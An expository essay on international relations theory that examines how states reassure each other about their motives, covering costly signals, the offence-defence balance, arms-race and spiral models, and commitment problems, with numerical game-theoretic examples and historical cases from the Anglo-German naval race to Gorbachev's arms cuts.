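Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker would give something up by lying. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) discusses a model by Robert Trager in which two states bargain over two issues. A state that admits to caring more about one issue loses its chance of concessions on the other, so the admission is believable. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible. A greedy state trying to look harmless has the opposite incentive, because it wants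 its rival to think that its hostile acts concern only matters the rival doesn't care about. Nazi Germany did this when it explained its aggression as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

Researchers usually divide costly signals into two kinds. An actor sinks costs when it bears a cost now, whatever happens later, as a state does when it fortifies disputed land. An actor ties its hands when it arranges to face a penalty later only if it breaks its word, as a leader does by making a public commitment that they would lose office for abandoning. Tying hands is more attractive to an honest actor, because it keeps its word and so never faces the penalty.

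Yoder argues that states can often bind themselves when they make threats but seldom when they offer reassurance. Voters tend to care about their country's reputation for firmness, so they may punish a leader who backs down from a threat but have less reason to punish one who withdraws a concession to a rival. Experiments have found that the public punishes broken assurances less than empty threats, or not at all. Kydd had suggested that leaders could bind themselves by publicly adopting a pacifist ideology. Yoder replies that this would also constrain them in dealing with hostile third parties, which could harm even a security seeker.

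First-round cooperation in Kydd's game doesn't fit neatly into either category. A greedy actor always gives up *a* by cooperating, but a security seeker loses *a* only if the other actor is greedy and gains *a* if the other is also a security seeker. Two security seekers that reassure each other therefore lose nothing. The standard term is "costly signal", though "risky signal" would describe the security seeker's position better.

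### When one side is growing stronger

Kydd's two rounds use the same payoffs apart from the stake. In practice, an actor that is weak now may expect to be strong by the second round, which gives it more to gain by waiting if it is greedy. If growing power raised the value of second-round exploitation from 2 to 4, the lowest stake that deters bluffing would double to 4*t*. A security seeker would not risk that much if trust were below one quarter.

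A weak but rising state has to behave well, because misbehaviour would bring opposition from stronger states and might stop its rise. Its good behaviour is therefore little evidence of what it will do once nobody can restrain it, which Yoder identifies as a major barrier to reassurance. In the early 2000s China cooperated with American-led norms and institutions. Some American observers pointed out that a greedy China would have done the same, and the United States responded by hedging, cooperating while also preparing to compete.

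Yoder describes two partial remedies, both of which rely on the declining state. It can impose limited containment on the rising state however that state behaves, so that a greedy one gains less by pretending. This makes the second-round prize in Kydd's game smaller, but it also penalises a rising security seeker that has done nothing wrong. Or the declining state can withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does there. This makes the first-round temptation larger, and a greedy state may take the ground given up. Yoder and Haynes still read the work on shifting power, including their own, as showing that reassurance remains possible in theory under these conditions.

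Rising power also complicates Kydd's example of the two treaties. A state may want the same trade rules as its partner but a very different security order, in which case cooperation over trade reveals little about security. Yoder observes that, conversely, states can quarrel over some issues even when their broader goals are compatible. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered much more to the Americans than to the British. As American power grew, these issues were settled in its favour, and the two countries' goals on the broader questions that remained were largely compatible. A British observer who had taken the earlier quarrels as a test of American greed would have been wrong.

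### When neither side knows what the other wants

Haynes and Yoder's *Offsetting Uncertainty* presents a model in which reassurance is easier when both sides are uncertain than when only one is. Most models, including Kydd's, assume that everyone knows which actions are cooperative. But on many issues, whether an action is cooperative depends on what the observer wants. One neighbour may welcome a government's decision to arm a rebel movement, while another sees it as a threat.

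A greedy actor that wants to deceive its neighbour must know what the neighbour hopes to see. If it doesn't, pretending is sure to set back its own aims and may not help, since the false signal may alarm the state it was meant to reassure. The actor does better to pursue its real aims, and its behaviour then reveals them. Haynes and Yoder illustrate this with the split between China and the Soviet Union.

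In the later *Mutual Uncertainty and Credible Communication*, Yoder and Haynes say that if the finding is correct, states can readily overcome misplaced suspicion under a range of realistic conditions. Those conditions exclude much of the security dilemma, because a state usually knows that its neighbour would prefer it to have fewer tanks on their common border. The model is more useful for questions of ideology, alliances and international rules, where a would-be deceiver may not know which position to feign.

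## Is reassurance too dangerous to attempt?

In Kydd's game, the stake of the first round can be set at the right size. States that fear each other's armies have less freedom to set it. The gestures most likely to calm a frightened neighbour are military, and their risks depend on weapons and geography as well as on what a government decides. Montgomery argued that under most conditions a military gesture is either too weak to convince anyone or too dangerous for a security seeker to make.

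As Kydd noted, giving up useless weapons proves nothing. A security seeker that wants to be believed has to scrap weapons that would be useful in an attack, but tanks that could seize a neighbour's province could also retake a lost one or help an ally.

Yoder finds a similar difficulty in each of the military gestures realists usually recommend, such as cutting forces, passing up easy conquests and signing arms control treaties. Giving up larger forces or more territory can leave even a peaceful state less safe. A treaty is convincing only if it favours the other side, because a greedy state would also sign one that left it relatively stronger. And a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour may tempt another to attack.

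### Why an advantage for defence may not help

In 1978 Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over offence, and when forces built for defence look different from forces built for attack. The first condition concerns the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) describes one common measure of this balance, the amount an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar a defender spends. If that amount is three dollars, defence has a large advantage. Theorists generally think mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders.

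Jervis's two conditions seem ideal for reassurance because a security seeker could buy only defensive forces, which would keep it safe and show its motives. Montgomery disagreed, arguing that nobody can read a state's motives from what it buys if offensive and defensive forces look alike, and that even if they look different, the result depends on the balance between offense and defense.

| Balance | What a security seeker risks by relying on defence | What observers learn |
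| --- | --- | --- |
| Offence has the advantage | Its safety, because attack is the more efficient use of money | A great deal, but few security seekers will take the risk |
| Neither has the advantage | Little, because defensive forces are good enough | A great deal, because a greedy state would give up a real chance of conquest |
| Defence has the advantage | Nothing | Little, because greedy states buy defensive forces too |

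Suppose again that 70 of 100 possible neighbours are security seekers and 30 are greedy. If defence is so strong that attacks rarely succeed, all the security seekers and perhaps 25 of the greedy states will buy only defensive forces. A neighbour with such forces then has a 70 in 95 chance of being a security seeker, or about 74 per cent, which is barely above the original 70 per cent. If neither offence nor defence has the advantage and only 5 greedy states limit themselves to defensive forces, the chance is 70 in 75, or about 93 per cent. If offence has a large advantage, perhaps only 7 security seekers will risk having only defensive forces. Observers will trust those 7 completely, but they won't be able to tell the other 63 from the 30 greedy states.

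When defence is strong, a modest cut in forces doesn't reassure other states. Attack is already so difficult that a greedy state would lose little by making the same cut, so only a large concession distinguishes a security seeker from a greedy one.

A purely defensive force can probably still reassure others when the balance is only close to Montgomery's neutral point, which matters because no real balance is exactly neutral. Greedy states differ in how greedy they are. Yoder notes that the most extreme of them will still buy offensive weapons when defence is more efficient, so a purely defensive force at least shows that a state is not one of those. The signal probably weakens gradually as defence grows stronger.

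Montgomery's argument is also about what states can learn about each other's motives, not whether they will fight. If defence is so strong that even greedy states choose defensive forces, those states have little hope of a successful attack. A security seeker may then be unable to prove its motives, but its neighbours can be fairly safe without trusting it. Blagden argues that the offence-defence balance is not a reliable guide to intentions but does influence whether a state with some reason to attack does so. Wide seas, for instance, make it hard for a great power to dominate another region, whatever it may want there. A large offensive advantage is the worst situation, because neighbours then most need reassurance and security seekers run the greatest risk by offering it.

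### Three attempts

Montgomery illustrated the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms policies.

Warships, which can blockade as well as protect, were a poor means of reassurance before 1914. In 1906 Britain's new Liberal government cut the number of large armoured ships it planned to build that year from four to three. The next year it offered to build only two if the coming peace conference at The Hague agreed on limits. The offer risked little, since Britain had just launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every older battleship. Many Germans concluded that Britain wanted to stop the arms race while it was ahead. Their government refused to discuss naval limits at The Hague. In 1908 it raised its programme from three large ships a year to four, and in 1909 Britain ordered eight.

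Britain's gesture put it at too little risk to convince Germany that it was peaceful. A much larger one would have endangered Britain, which imported most of its grain by sea. The case is weaker evidence about how two security seekers behave, because Germany had ambitions beyond security. A German government that wanted to challenge Britain at sea might have kept building warships even if it had been certain that Britain was peaceful.

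Khrushchev's cuts were far bigger. By Soviet figures, the armed forces shrank from about 5.8 million people in 1955 to 3.6 million at the start of 1960, when Khrushchev announced a further cut of 1.2 million. But he also said that nuclear missiles now did much of the soldiers' work, and Soviet leaders threatened other countries with those missiles in the disputes over Suez and Berlin. American officials attributed the cuts to the new weapons and a shortage of labour. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, suggested that the discharged soldiers might go to work making nuclear weapons. Khrushchev suspended the last round of cuts in 1961, during the Berlin crisis.

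The American doubts were reasonable. A greedy Soviet Union that planned to get its way by nuclear threats would have given up little by sending infantry home, so the number of soldiers was a poor measure of the sacrifice.

Gorbachev's concessions were harder to explain away. David Nathan's *Elusive Equality* describes how he abandoned the Soviet pursuit of nuclear equality and made many concessions to get the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and each let the other's inspectors onto its bases. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops without waiting for anything in return, and would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with assault and river-crossing units. NATO had expected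 forces like these to lead an invasion, so a greedy Soviet Union would have had good reason to keep them there.

Nuclear weapons still protected the Soviet Union itself, but its control of Eastern Europe depended partly on its troops there, and the region's communist governments fell within about a year. Western leaders changed their minds about the Soviet Union at different speeds. In Moscow in 1988, Ronald Reagan said that his description of it as an evil empire belonged to another era. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the new president, George H. W. Bush, still suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western alliance. Much of that suspicion faded after the Soviet Union gave up control of Eastern Europe.

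Rosato argued in a 2021 book that the superpowers continued to mistrust each other even then. That may be right, but they still made deep cuts in their arms. A rational state needs only enough trust to take the next step, which may be much less than complete trust.

Gorbachev's success also complicates Montgomery's view of defensive advantage. Nuclear retaliation made it almost impossible to conquer either superpower, giving defence an extreme advantage. As Montgomery would expect, it took very large concessions to convince the West. But the same weapons made those concessions safe enough to make. A strong defence means that a state has to make larger concessions, but it also makes them less dangerous, and it isn't obvious which effect is usually larger.

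### Can a state ever know enough?

Montgomery thought reassurance could work under the right conditions. Offensive realists, who hold that great powers must seek as much power as they can to be safe, doubt that it can ever work. The best known offensive realist, the political scientist John Mearsheimer, starts from five assumptions: states live in anarchy, great powers can all hurt each other, none can be certain what the others intend, survival is their main goal, and all are rational. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), he again describes competition between great powers as endemic.

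Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, objects that Mearsheimer's assumptions about uncertainty, survival and rationality are either untenable or insufficient, depending on how one reads them. For example, the uncertainty assumption is true but proves little if it means only that states are never completely certain. If it means that they have no useful evidence at all, it would support Mearsheimer's conclusion but is hard to believe.

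Rosato has tried to show that states have very poor evidence of each other's intentions. In a 2015 policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, he argued that only a handful of people in each government know its plans for using force, and that they can keep these secret or lie about them, even in a democracy. Even historians with access to the archives disagree about what imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted. States can't tell much from each other's weapons either. Great powers need a mixture of forces for their many missions, and delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 failed to agree on which weapons were offensive. Deep arms cuts would be better evidence, but states rarely make them because they fear both being weak and looking weak.

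Deception makes this worse. Rosato points out that a state that plans to attack may act peacefully to lull its victim, and a peaceful state may act aggressively to deter attackers. Rosato also shares Glaser's view that a state that wants only security may still attack to get it, which is a real difficulty for Kydd's argument.

Rosato and Kydd may disagree less about logic than about how good the evidence is. In the earlier example, three independent signs of peaceful motives, each twice as common among security seekers as among greedy states, raised trust from 54 to about 90 per cent. If each were only 1.2 times as common, trust would reach only about 67 per cent. Secrecy and deception are good reasons to think that the true ratio is often nearer to 1.2. But the evidence would be worthless only if the ratio were exactly 1, and Rosato's arguments don't show that it is. Yoder adds that in formal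 models the greediest states usually reveal themselves, because they would rather take what they want now than wait, so restraint is some evidence that a state is not among the greediest.

Rosato considers future intentions a bigger problem than present ones, because leaders and circumstances change. Suppose a state is 95 per cent sure that its neighbour is a security seeker today, and that a security seeker has a 2 per cent chance each year of turning greedy. With no further evidence, the state should be only about 78 per cent sure that its neighbour will be a security seeker in ten years. This is a good reason to prefer concessions that can be reversed. If a hostile government takes over next door, a state can usually recall soldiers it has sent home, but it can't easily take back a mountain border it has ceded.

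Rosato (2026) goes further in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*. He argues that great powers are always in the security dilemma, and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security, though with varying intensity. Theorists of the offence-defence balance, by contrast, think that great powers can sometimes escape the dilemma or cooperate in spite of it. Rosato tests his argument against the history of the great powers from 1871 to 1990. Even if they did compete for most of that time, this would not be enough to count against Kydd, for two reasons. Some of them, such as Nazi Germany, were plainly greedy, and Kydd expects competition with greedy states. And competing for the means to security may mean only that states arm and look for allies, not that they go to war.

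### Should a rational state assume the worst?

Shiping Tang debated uncertainty and reassurance with Montgomery in *International Security* in 2007. The following year, in "Fear in International Politics: Two Positions", he argued that there are only two basic positions on how states should cope with the fear that comes from uncertainty about each other's intentions. Offensive realists hold that states should assume the worst, which in effect removes the uncertainty by treating everyone as hostile. Most other theorists hold that states should not always assume the worst, and that they can and should try to reduce their uncertainty. Tang argued that each position is an extra assumption, because neither follows from the other things these theorists assume, such as anarchy.

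In *Dueling Realisms* (1997), Brooks had already divided realists in much the same way. One group, which includes Waltz, assumes that states respond to the mere possibility of attack, while the other assumes that they respond to its probability. Brooks found that the first group gives three reasons for worst-case thinking: war can destroy a state; nobody can read intentions with complete certainty, and they may change overnight; and a state's own defences are the only real guarantee of its safety.

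Brooks accepted that all three might be true but denied that they force a rational state to assume the worst. Military preparations are expensive, so a state that is unlikely to be attacked may sensibly accept a small risk in return for a stronger economy. His examples were Britain in the mid-1930s, the Soviet Union in the late 1980s and Ukraine in the 1990s. Britain was at war with Germany by 1939, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014, so accepting a risk can turn out badly. A bad outcome may show that the government misjudged the odds, but it doesn't show that the decision was irrational.

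The payoffs in Kydd's game show how much an actor can lose by considering only the worst case. The worst result of cooperating is −1 and the worst result of defecting is 0, so such an actor always defects, even when it is 99.9 per cent sure that the other is a security seeker. At that level of trust, cooperating is worth about 2 on average and defecting about 1, so the actor gives up half its expected payoff to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk.

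The more an actor could lose, the more trust it needs before it cooperates. However high that threshold is, the actor is still weighing probabilities and would cooperate if its trust rose above it.

Even for a state that cares about nothing except survival, cutting its forces to reassure a neighbour can be safer than arming, without certainty that the neighbour can be trusted. Suppose the state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its neighbour is greedy, and that a greedy neighbour would have a 50 per cent chance of destroying it after the cut. The cut then carries a 5 per cent risk of destruction. The state has to compare this with the risk from arming, which might start an arms race that leads to a war that destroys it. If that risk is 8 per cent, the cut is safer, and if it is 2 per cent, arming is.

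A fully rational state can ignore the odds only when one choice is best whatever the odds are. This is true of a greedy actor in Kydd's game and of Jervis's householder with barred windows. Security seekers in a security dilemma have to consider the odds, because their defences frighten others. They must do so even when the evidence is vague, since choosing by expected value requires some probability, however rough.

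Brooks also concluded that if anarchy doesn't force states to assume the worst, theories that rely on worst-case thinking must get that assumption from somewhere else. Brooks thought they had replaced an older theory that people are naturally aggressive with one that people are naturally fearful. This helps Kydd, because conflict that comes from more fear than the evidence supports is a product of bias, one of the two explanations Kydd had left open.

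### The danger of doing nothing

A state can still fall into worst-case thinking if it counts the risk of making a concession but not the risk of refusing one. The payoffs used so far give mutual defection a value of 0, but if it might lead to war, its value could be −0.5. The trust a security seeker needs before cooperating in a single round then falls from one half to one third. Jervis had made the general point that cooperation becomes more likely as mutual hostility becomes more damaging.

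A government can also lower the risk by starting with a smaller step. Kydd's results on the range of workable stakes suggest that a small first step may be enough to justify a larger second one, and Gorbachev moved by stages. Montgomery's argument limits this approach, because a small military step may reveal almost nothing if defence has a large advantage, and even a modest one may be dangerous if offence does.

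Glaser has argued since the 1990s that restraint and cooperation can be the safest policy. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) accepts that the usual policy towards a greedy state is to deter it, but notes that an insecure state needs a more complicated policy. A government that can't tell which kind of state it faces has to choose between Jervis's deterrence and spiral models, and wrongly choosing either one can be the worse mistake.

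Glaser's example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up almost all defences against long-range missiles. Such defences could encourage a first strike, because a country that had them might think it could shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left. By limiting them, each superpower protected the other's ability to retaliate. This removed one reason for an arms race and one reason for a frightened government to attack in a crisis. Neither side had to trust the other very far, because satellites could spot the large radars that a nationwide defence would need, and building one would have taken years. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

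## Can fully rational security seekers still end up fighting?

Montgomery and Rosato doubt that states can easily get good evidence of each other's motives. Game theorists have built models in which actors who want only safety, and who make no errors of reasoning, still arm or fight. Glaser thinks this can happen. In GW Research (2011), a university magazine, he wrote that if China and the United States both sought only security, they could still "potentially" end up in armed conflict.

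Kydd assumed that security seekers clash only if they suspect greed, that rational actors use all the evidence, and that security seekers can supply evidence that greedy actors could imitate only by giving up something they value. Each of these models drops at least one of those assumptions.

### One greedy government in a hundred

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that a tiny chance of greed can make everyone arm. In their game, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. The cost of building differs between governments, and each knows only its own. A government that builds alone makes a small gain. A government that doesn't build while the other does suffers a loss larger than any government's cost of building.

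Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the gain from building alone is 1, and the loss from being left behind is 120. One government in a hundred has a cost below 1 and is greedy, because it would build even if it were sure the other would not. The other 99 are security seekers, which would prefer that nobody built.

A security seeker with a cost of 2 does not want to build for its own sake. But if it holds back, it has a 1 per cent chance of losing 120, an expected loss of 1.2. If it builds, it expects to lose only about 1, so it builds. So does every other government with a cost below about 2.2. Everyone can work this out, so everyone now puts the chance of facing new weapons at 2.2 per cent. That leads governments with costs of up to 3.6 to build, and so on.

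| Step in the reasoning | Governments that build |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 66% |
| 18 | 100% |

By the eighteenth step, even a government with a cost of 100 builds. It still thinks the other government is 99 per cent likely to be a security seeker, but it expects a security seeker to build out of fear. This is the game's only equilibrium, and rational players can reach it just by ruling out, step by step, choices that could never be best.

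With the payoffs used earlier, trust above one half was enough for cooperation. All security seekers in that example had the same payoffs, so none of them was afraid enough to defect over a 1 per cent chance that the other side was greedy, and the chain could not start. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about Kydd's 1997 model.

The chain requires enough security seekers that are almost greedy. Baliga and Sjöström's exact requirement, the multiplier condition, is that for every cost *c*, the share of governments with costs below *c* is at least *c* divided by the loss from being left behind. Evenly spread costs satisfy this condition. Suppose instead that low costs are rare, so that the share of governments with costs below *c* is (*c*/100)², and that the gain from building alone is 10. One government in a hundred is still greedy, but the chain stops when about 1.3 per cent of governments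 are building. All governments might still build because they expected each other to, but they would not be forced to.

The chain also breaks if one government can prove what its cost is. In the example with evenly spread costs, about 98% of governments have a cost above about 2.2. A government that proved its cost was that high would do better to hold back, and any security seeker facing it could then hold back too. The arms race happens because the game drops the assumption that security seekers can supply evidence, so no government has a chance to offer this proof.

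### When talk breaks the chain

Baliga and Sjöström then let the governments exchange messages before they choose. This cheap talk can work, even though announcements were worthless in Kydd's reassurance game.

In this equilibrium, governments with high costs call themselves doves and mean it. Governments with the lowest costs, including all the greedy ones, also call themselves doves but plan to build weapons. Governments with costs in between call themselves hawks. If two hawks meet, neither builds. If a hawk meets a dove, both build. If two doves meet, only the insincere ones build.

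No government gains by changing its message. A greedy government mainly wants the other side to stay unarmed, and it has the best chance of that if it calls itself a dove. A high-cost government would get into more arms races if it called itself a hawk. The governments in between care most about matching what the other side does, so they call themselves hawks. This provokes most of the governments they meet, but they always know what to expect. A greedy government never calls itself a hawk, so a hawkish message proves that the sender is not greedy.

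Talk stops fear from spreading because the governments that would have passed it along have identified themselves as hawks. With the evenly spread costs above, neither government builds in about 63 per cent of meetings, whereas without talk both always build. If one government in 10,000 is greedy, the figure is about 95 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström classify Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep, as an insincere dove, and Reagan as a hawk who later made successful arms agreements.

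This result supports Kydd's argument, since security seekers can sometimes avoid an arms race without sacrificing anything. But it holds only if greedy governments are rare. Both sides must also expect messages to carry this meaning, because there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores them.

### Certain of each other, but still defecting

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) presents a case that is harder for Kydd to explain. Two countries can still defect even when each is certain that both would return cooperation and that the other is certain of this too.

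The uncertainty in their model is about the offence-defence balance. If offence has the advantage, each country would rather attack a cooperative partner than live in peace with it, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If defence has the advantage, they are in a stag hunt. Suppose the balance is a number that is positive when defence has the advantage. One country knows the number, and the other has an estimate that is within 1 of it. If the estimate is above 1, the second country is certain that they are in a stag hunt. If it is above 2, the second country is also certain that the first is certain of this, and each further point adds another layer of certainty about the other's certainty.

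If the lone cooperator loses 2 instead of 1, and the security seeker's other payoffs stay the same as before, a country cooperates only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. Suppose countries cooperate only when the number they see is at or above some cutoff. A country that sees exactly the cutoff thinks there is an even chance that the other sees a lower number and defects. It therefore thinks the other is at most one-half likely to cooperate, which is less than the two-thirds it needs, so it defects. This contradicts the assumption that countries cooperate at the cutoff. The same contradiction arises at every cutoff, so nobody cooperates, however strongly the evidence favours defence.

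Talking may not help. A country that is about to defect still gains if the other cooperates, so it sends whichever message is most likely to bring that about. Acharya and Ramsay proved that if only one side can send messages, and it has a finite number to choose from, talk never produces cooperation in this game. They also proved that when both sides can speak but each has only two possible messages, talk fails if a country must be more than seven-eighths sure that the other will cooperate before doing so itself. They left open whether a richer conversation could work. Governments in Baliga and Sjöström's game have reasons to send different messages because they differ in how much they gain or lose from arming, whereas the countries here differ only in their evidence about the same fact.

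The result does not assume, as Kydd does, that security seekers clash only if they suspect each other of greed. It also leaves out costly signals, which Acharya and Ramsay suspect would be effective in many situations. The result depends on how much confidence cooperation requires. With the original payoffs, the requirement is exactly one half, which is the borderline. If a country needs to be only one-third sure of the other, cooperation becomes possible again at high enough numbers.

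Real governments don't reason through dozens of layers of belief, and Acharya and Ramsay offer the layers as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions. Taken literally, the argument oddly implies that a government that stopped after two or three layers might cooperate where a fully rational one could not. The layers of doubt come from private information, so the two countries could avoid them simply by watching the same weapon test and knowing that they have both seen it.

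### False reports about motives

Kydd's 2005 book includes a game in which security seekers defect against each other because their evidence happens to be misleading. In this spiral-of-fear game, as in the 1997 arms-race model, each actor starts with a private and usually correct report on the other's type. Both then choose once, simultaneously.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 actors are security seekers and that reports are right 80 per cent of the time. A favourable report raises trust to about 90 per cent and an unfavourable one lowers it to about 37 per cent. With the original payoffs, a security seeker cooperates after a favourable report and defects after an unfavourable one. Both parties defect in about 45 of every 100 meetings, but both are security seekers in only 2 of those 45. In another 16 meetings, both are security seekers and a false report leads just one of them to defect.

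Better information makes the tragic cases much rarer. If reports are right 95 per cent of the time, two security seekers defect against each other in about one meeting in 800. Higher initial trust helps even more. If 90 of every 100 actors are security seekers, an unfavourable report with 80 per cent accuracy still leaves trust at 69 per cent, which is high enough for security seekers to cooperate.

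This is why Kydd could accept that tragic spirals happen and still think they explain few conflicts. Security seekers in this game use all their evidence, but they cannot add to it through their own behaviour. In Kydd's two-round reassurance game they can, which should make tragic conflicts rarer still.

### Misread actions

Acemoglu and Wolitzky questioned whether better information makes tragic conflict disappear. In their model, actors take turns moving first, and the second actor sometimes mistakes cooperation for defection but never the reverse.

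Taking turns makes cooperation easier. Suppose nobody misreads a move and a security seeker moving second copies the first move. If the first actor defects, the second does too, and the first gets 0. If the first actor cooperates, it gets 2 from a security seeker and loses 1 to a greedy actor, so cooperating is worthwhile when trust is above one third. When both choose at once, trust has to be at least one half. Above one third, taking turns also rules out the equilibrium in which security seekers defect only because they expect defection. A security seeker moving second knows that only another security seeker would open with cooperation, so it cooperates in return, and the first actor can count on that.

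Mistakes can undo this. Suppose trust starts at 60 per cent and an actor misreads one cooperative move in 20, which raises the trust needed to move first from 33 to about 35 per cent. In the first round, Athens cooperates but Sparta misreads this as hostile. Sparta's trust falls to about 7 per cent, so it defects when its turn comes to move first. Athens doesn't know about Sparta's mistake. It considers that one of them may have misread a move, but greed is a more likely explanation, so its trust falls to about 13 per cent and it defects in the third round. Sparta expected either type of opponent to defect, so it learns nothing, and neither side ever cooperates again.

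Athens and Sparta become trapped only because Athens cannot see that Sparta has misread a move. If it could, Athens would keep cooperating until Sparta read one correctly.

The trap also depends on assuming that each actor cares only about the current round. Acemoglu and Wolitzky adopted this assumption to keep the model simple, but it removes any reason for a security seeker to accept a loss now to prove its motives, which Kydd's argument requires. At 13 per cent trust, Athens would expect to lose about 0.6 in the current round by trying cooperation again, and to gain about 0.24 in each later round from the chance that Sparta is a security seeker after all. If greedy actors never bluff, three later rounds would be enough to justify the attempt, so a patient security seeker could escape the trap.

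In another version, each actor remembers only the other's last opening move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this to two communities in which each generation inherits the current state of relations but no reliable account of how it arose. Conflict then comes in cycles. As time passes, there have been more chances for an accident to start the conflict, so the conflict becomes weaker evidence of either side's motives. Eventually someone reasons that it probably began by accident and tries cooperation.

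With the numbers above, a fresh start comes every nine rounds, and two security seekers spend about 22 per cent of rounds in conflict. If actors misread only one cooperative move in 100, accidents are rarer, but each one looks like stronger evidence of greed, so a fresh start comes only every 42 rounds. The two still spend about 19 per cent of rounds in conflict. This share never falls to zero as mistakes become rarer, which contradicts Kydd's expectation that tragic spirals will be a small proportion of conflicts "especially as information improves".

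Tragic conflicts can still be a minority of all conflicts. At 60 per cent trust, 36 of every 100 pairs consist of two security seekers, and in every other pair at least one actor always defects. Conflicts between security seekers then make up about a tenth of the total at either rate of mistakes. Kydd's assumption that rational actors use all the available evidence holds only in a limited sense here, because the past events that would clear up the misunderstanding are no longer available to anyone.

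### When both know that neither is greedy

In the remaining cases, the actors have no doubts about each other's present motives. They could still end up in the stag hunt's worse equilibrium, where each defects because it expects the other to. Kydd set this outcome aside, and how good his reasons are depends on whether the actors can talk and whether they can see each other's moves.

The obvious reason to set it aside is that the two can agree to cooperate. But in 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a promise to cooperate doesn't prove anything about the speaker's plans. With the earlier payoffs, a security seeker that plans to defect gets 1 if the other cooperates and 0 if it doesn't, so it would make the same promise. Still, a speaker that expects to be believed has good reason to keep its promise, because if the other cooperates, it gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by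 defecting. Promises should therefore usually lead two such actors to cooperate, although their rationality alone doesn't guarantee it.

Security seekers can avoid fighting if one side can cooperate first and the other can see it. The second side then does best to cooperate too, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game. States can often do this with arms, because building a fleet takes years and a rival can watch the shipyards. They can't do it with a surprise attack, where each side has to decide without seeing what the other has decided, and may not get a second chance.

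Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that fear could reinforce itself in this situation, with each side tempted to strike because the other might strike out of fear. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, notes that the political scientist Robert Powell later denied that this happens between rational adversaries. Baliga and Sjöström's game supports Schelling if there is at least a small chance that one side is greedy. If both sides know that neither is greedy, and know that they both know it, nothing sets off the fear. Both could still defect if each expected the other to, but it's hard to see why two rational actors that could talk would come to expect the outcome that both like less.

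### Is an actor that would strike first still a security seeker?

A large enough first-strike advantage seems to make any actor attack. If a surprise attack were worth 3 in the earlier table and mutual peace 2, a security seeker would gain more by attacking a peaceful partner, as a greedy actor does. Baliga and Sjöström say that the security dilemma then becomes a deterrence problem, which talk can't solve. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, countries have payoffs like these whenever offence has the advantage.

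Whether such an actor is greedy depends on why it prefers to attack. Consider two states that care only about survival. If neither attacks, both are certain to survive. If one strikes first, it has a 90 per cent chance of survival and the other has a 50 per cent chance. If they strike together, each has a 70 per cent chance. Each state should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. If being struck first left only a 10 per cent chance of survival, it would need to be about 86 per cent sure. Even a successful surprise attack carries some risk, so these states never prefer attack to an assured peace. A first-strike advantage makes them harder to reassure, but they are still security seekers in a stag hunt.

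The answer changes if the states also want something from each other. Suppose they are dividing a prize worth 1, each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, and the state that strikes first has a 65 per cent chance of winning the whole prize. Attacking first is then worth 0.55 to either state, and no division can give both that much. If striking first gave only a 55 per cent chance, attacking would be worth 0.45 and an equal split would satisfy both. According to Game Theory 101's teaching page *Preemptive War*, such wars occur when the advantage of striking first outweighs the losses from fighting, which it rarely does.

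Even with the 65 per cent advantage, both states would do better with an equal split than with war, since a war in which neither had the initiative would give each only 0.4 on average. But neither can make a binding promise not to strike. This is a commitment problem, and it would exist even if neither doubted the other's motives.

### A preventive war

Fearon argued that rational states fail for essentially two reasons to find a bargain that both prefer to war: they have private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent, or they face commitment problems. The declining state that fights for a disputed province while it is still strong has a commitment problem. A numerical example shows when fighting is its better choice.

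Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. A tenth of its value can be enjoyed today and the rest comes later. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but B is growing stronger, so A would win a later war with probability only 0.3. The winner takes whatever is left of the prize, and each side's losses from a war equal a tenth of what is at stake.

If A fights today, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.6. If it waits, B can give it at most the whole of today's tenth. Later, B could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the remaining prize by fighting, so it will never leave A more than 0.4 of it. Waiting is therefore worth at most

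0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.

A does better by fighting, although the war is wasteful for both and leaves B with an expected payoff of only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. B would willingly promise A today's tenth and 60 per cent of the rest, which would give A 0.64 and B 0.36. But once B was strong, it would do better to break that promise, and A knows this.

The speed and size of the shift matter. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, waiting could be worth as much as 0.64 and A would have no need to fight. A would also have no need to fight if half of the prize's value could be enjoyed today, because B could then compensate A before the balance changed. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that large, rapid shifts in power also explain first-strike wars and wars over things that affect future bargaining strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. In the first-strike case, a state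 that passes up its chance to attack gives its opponent the advantage.

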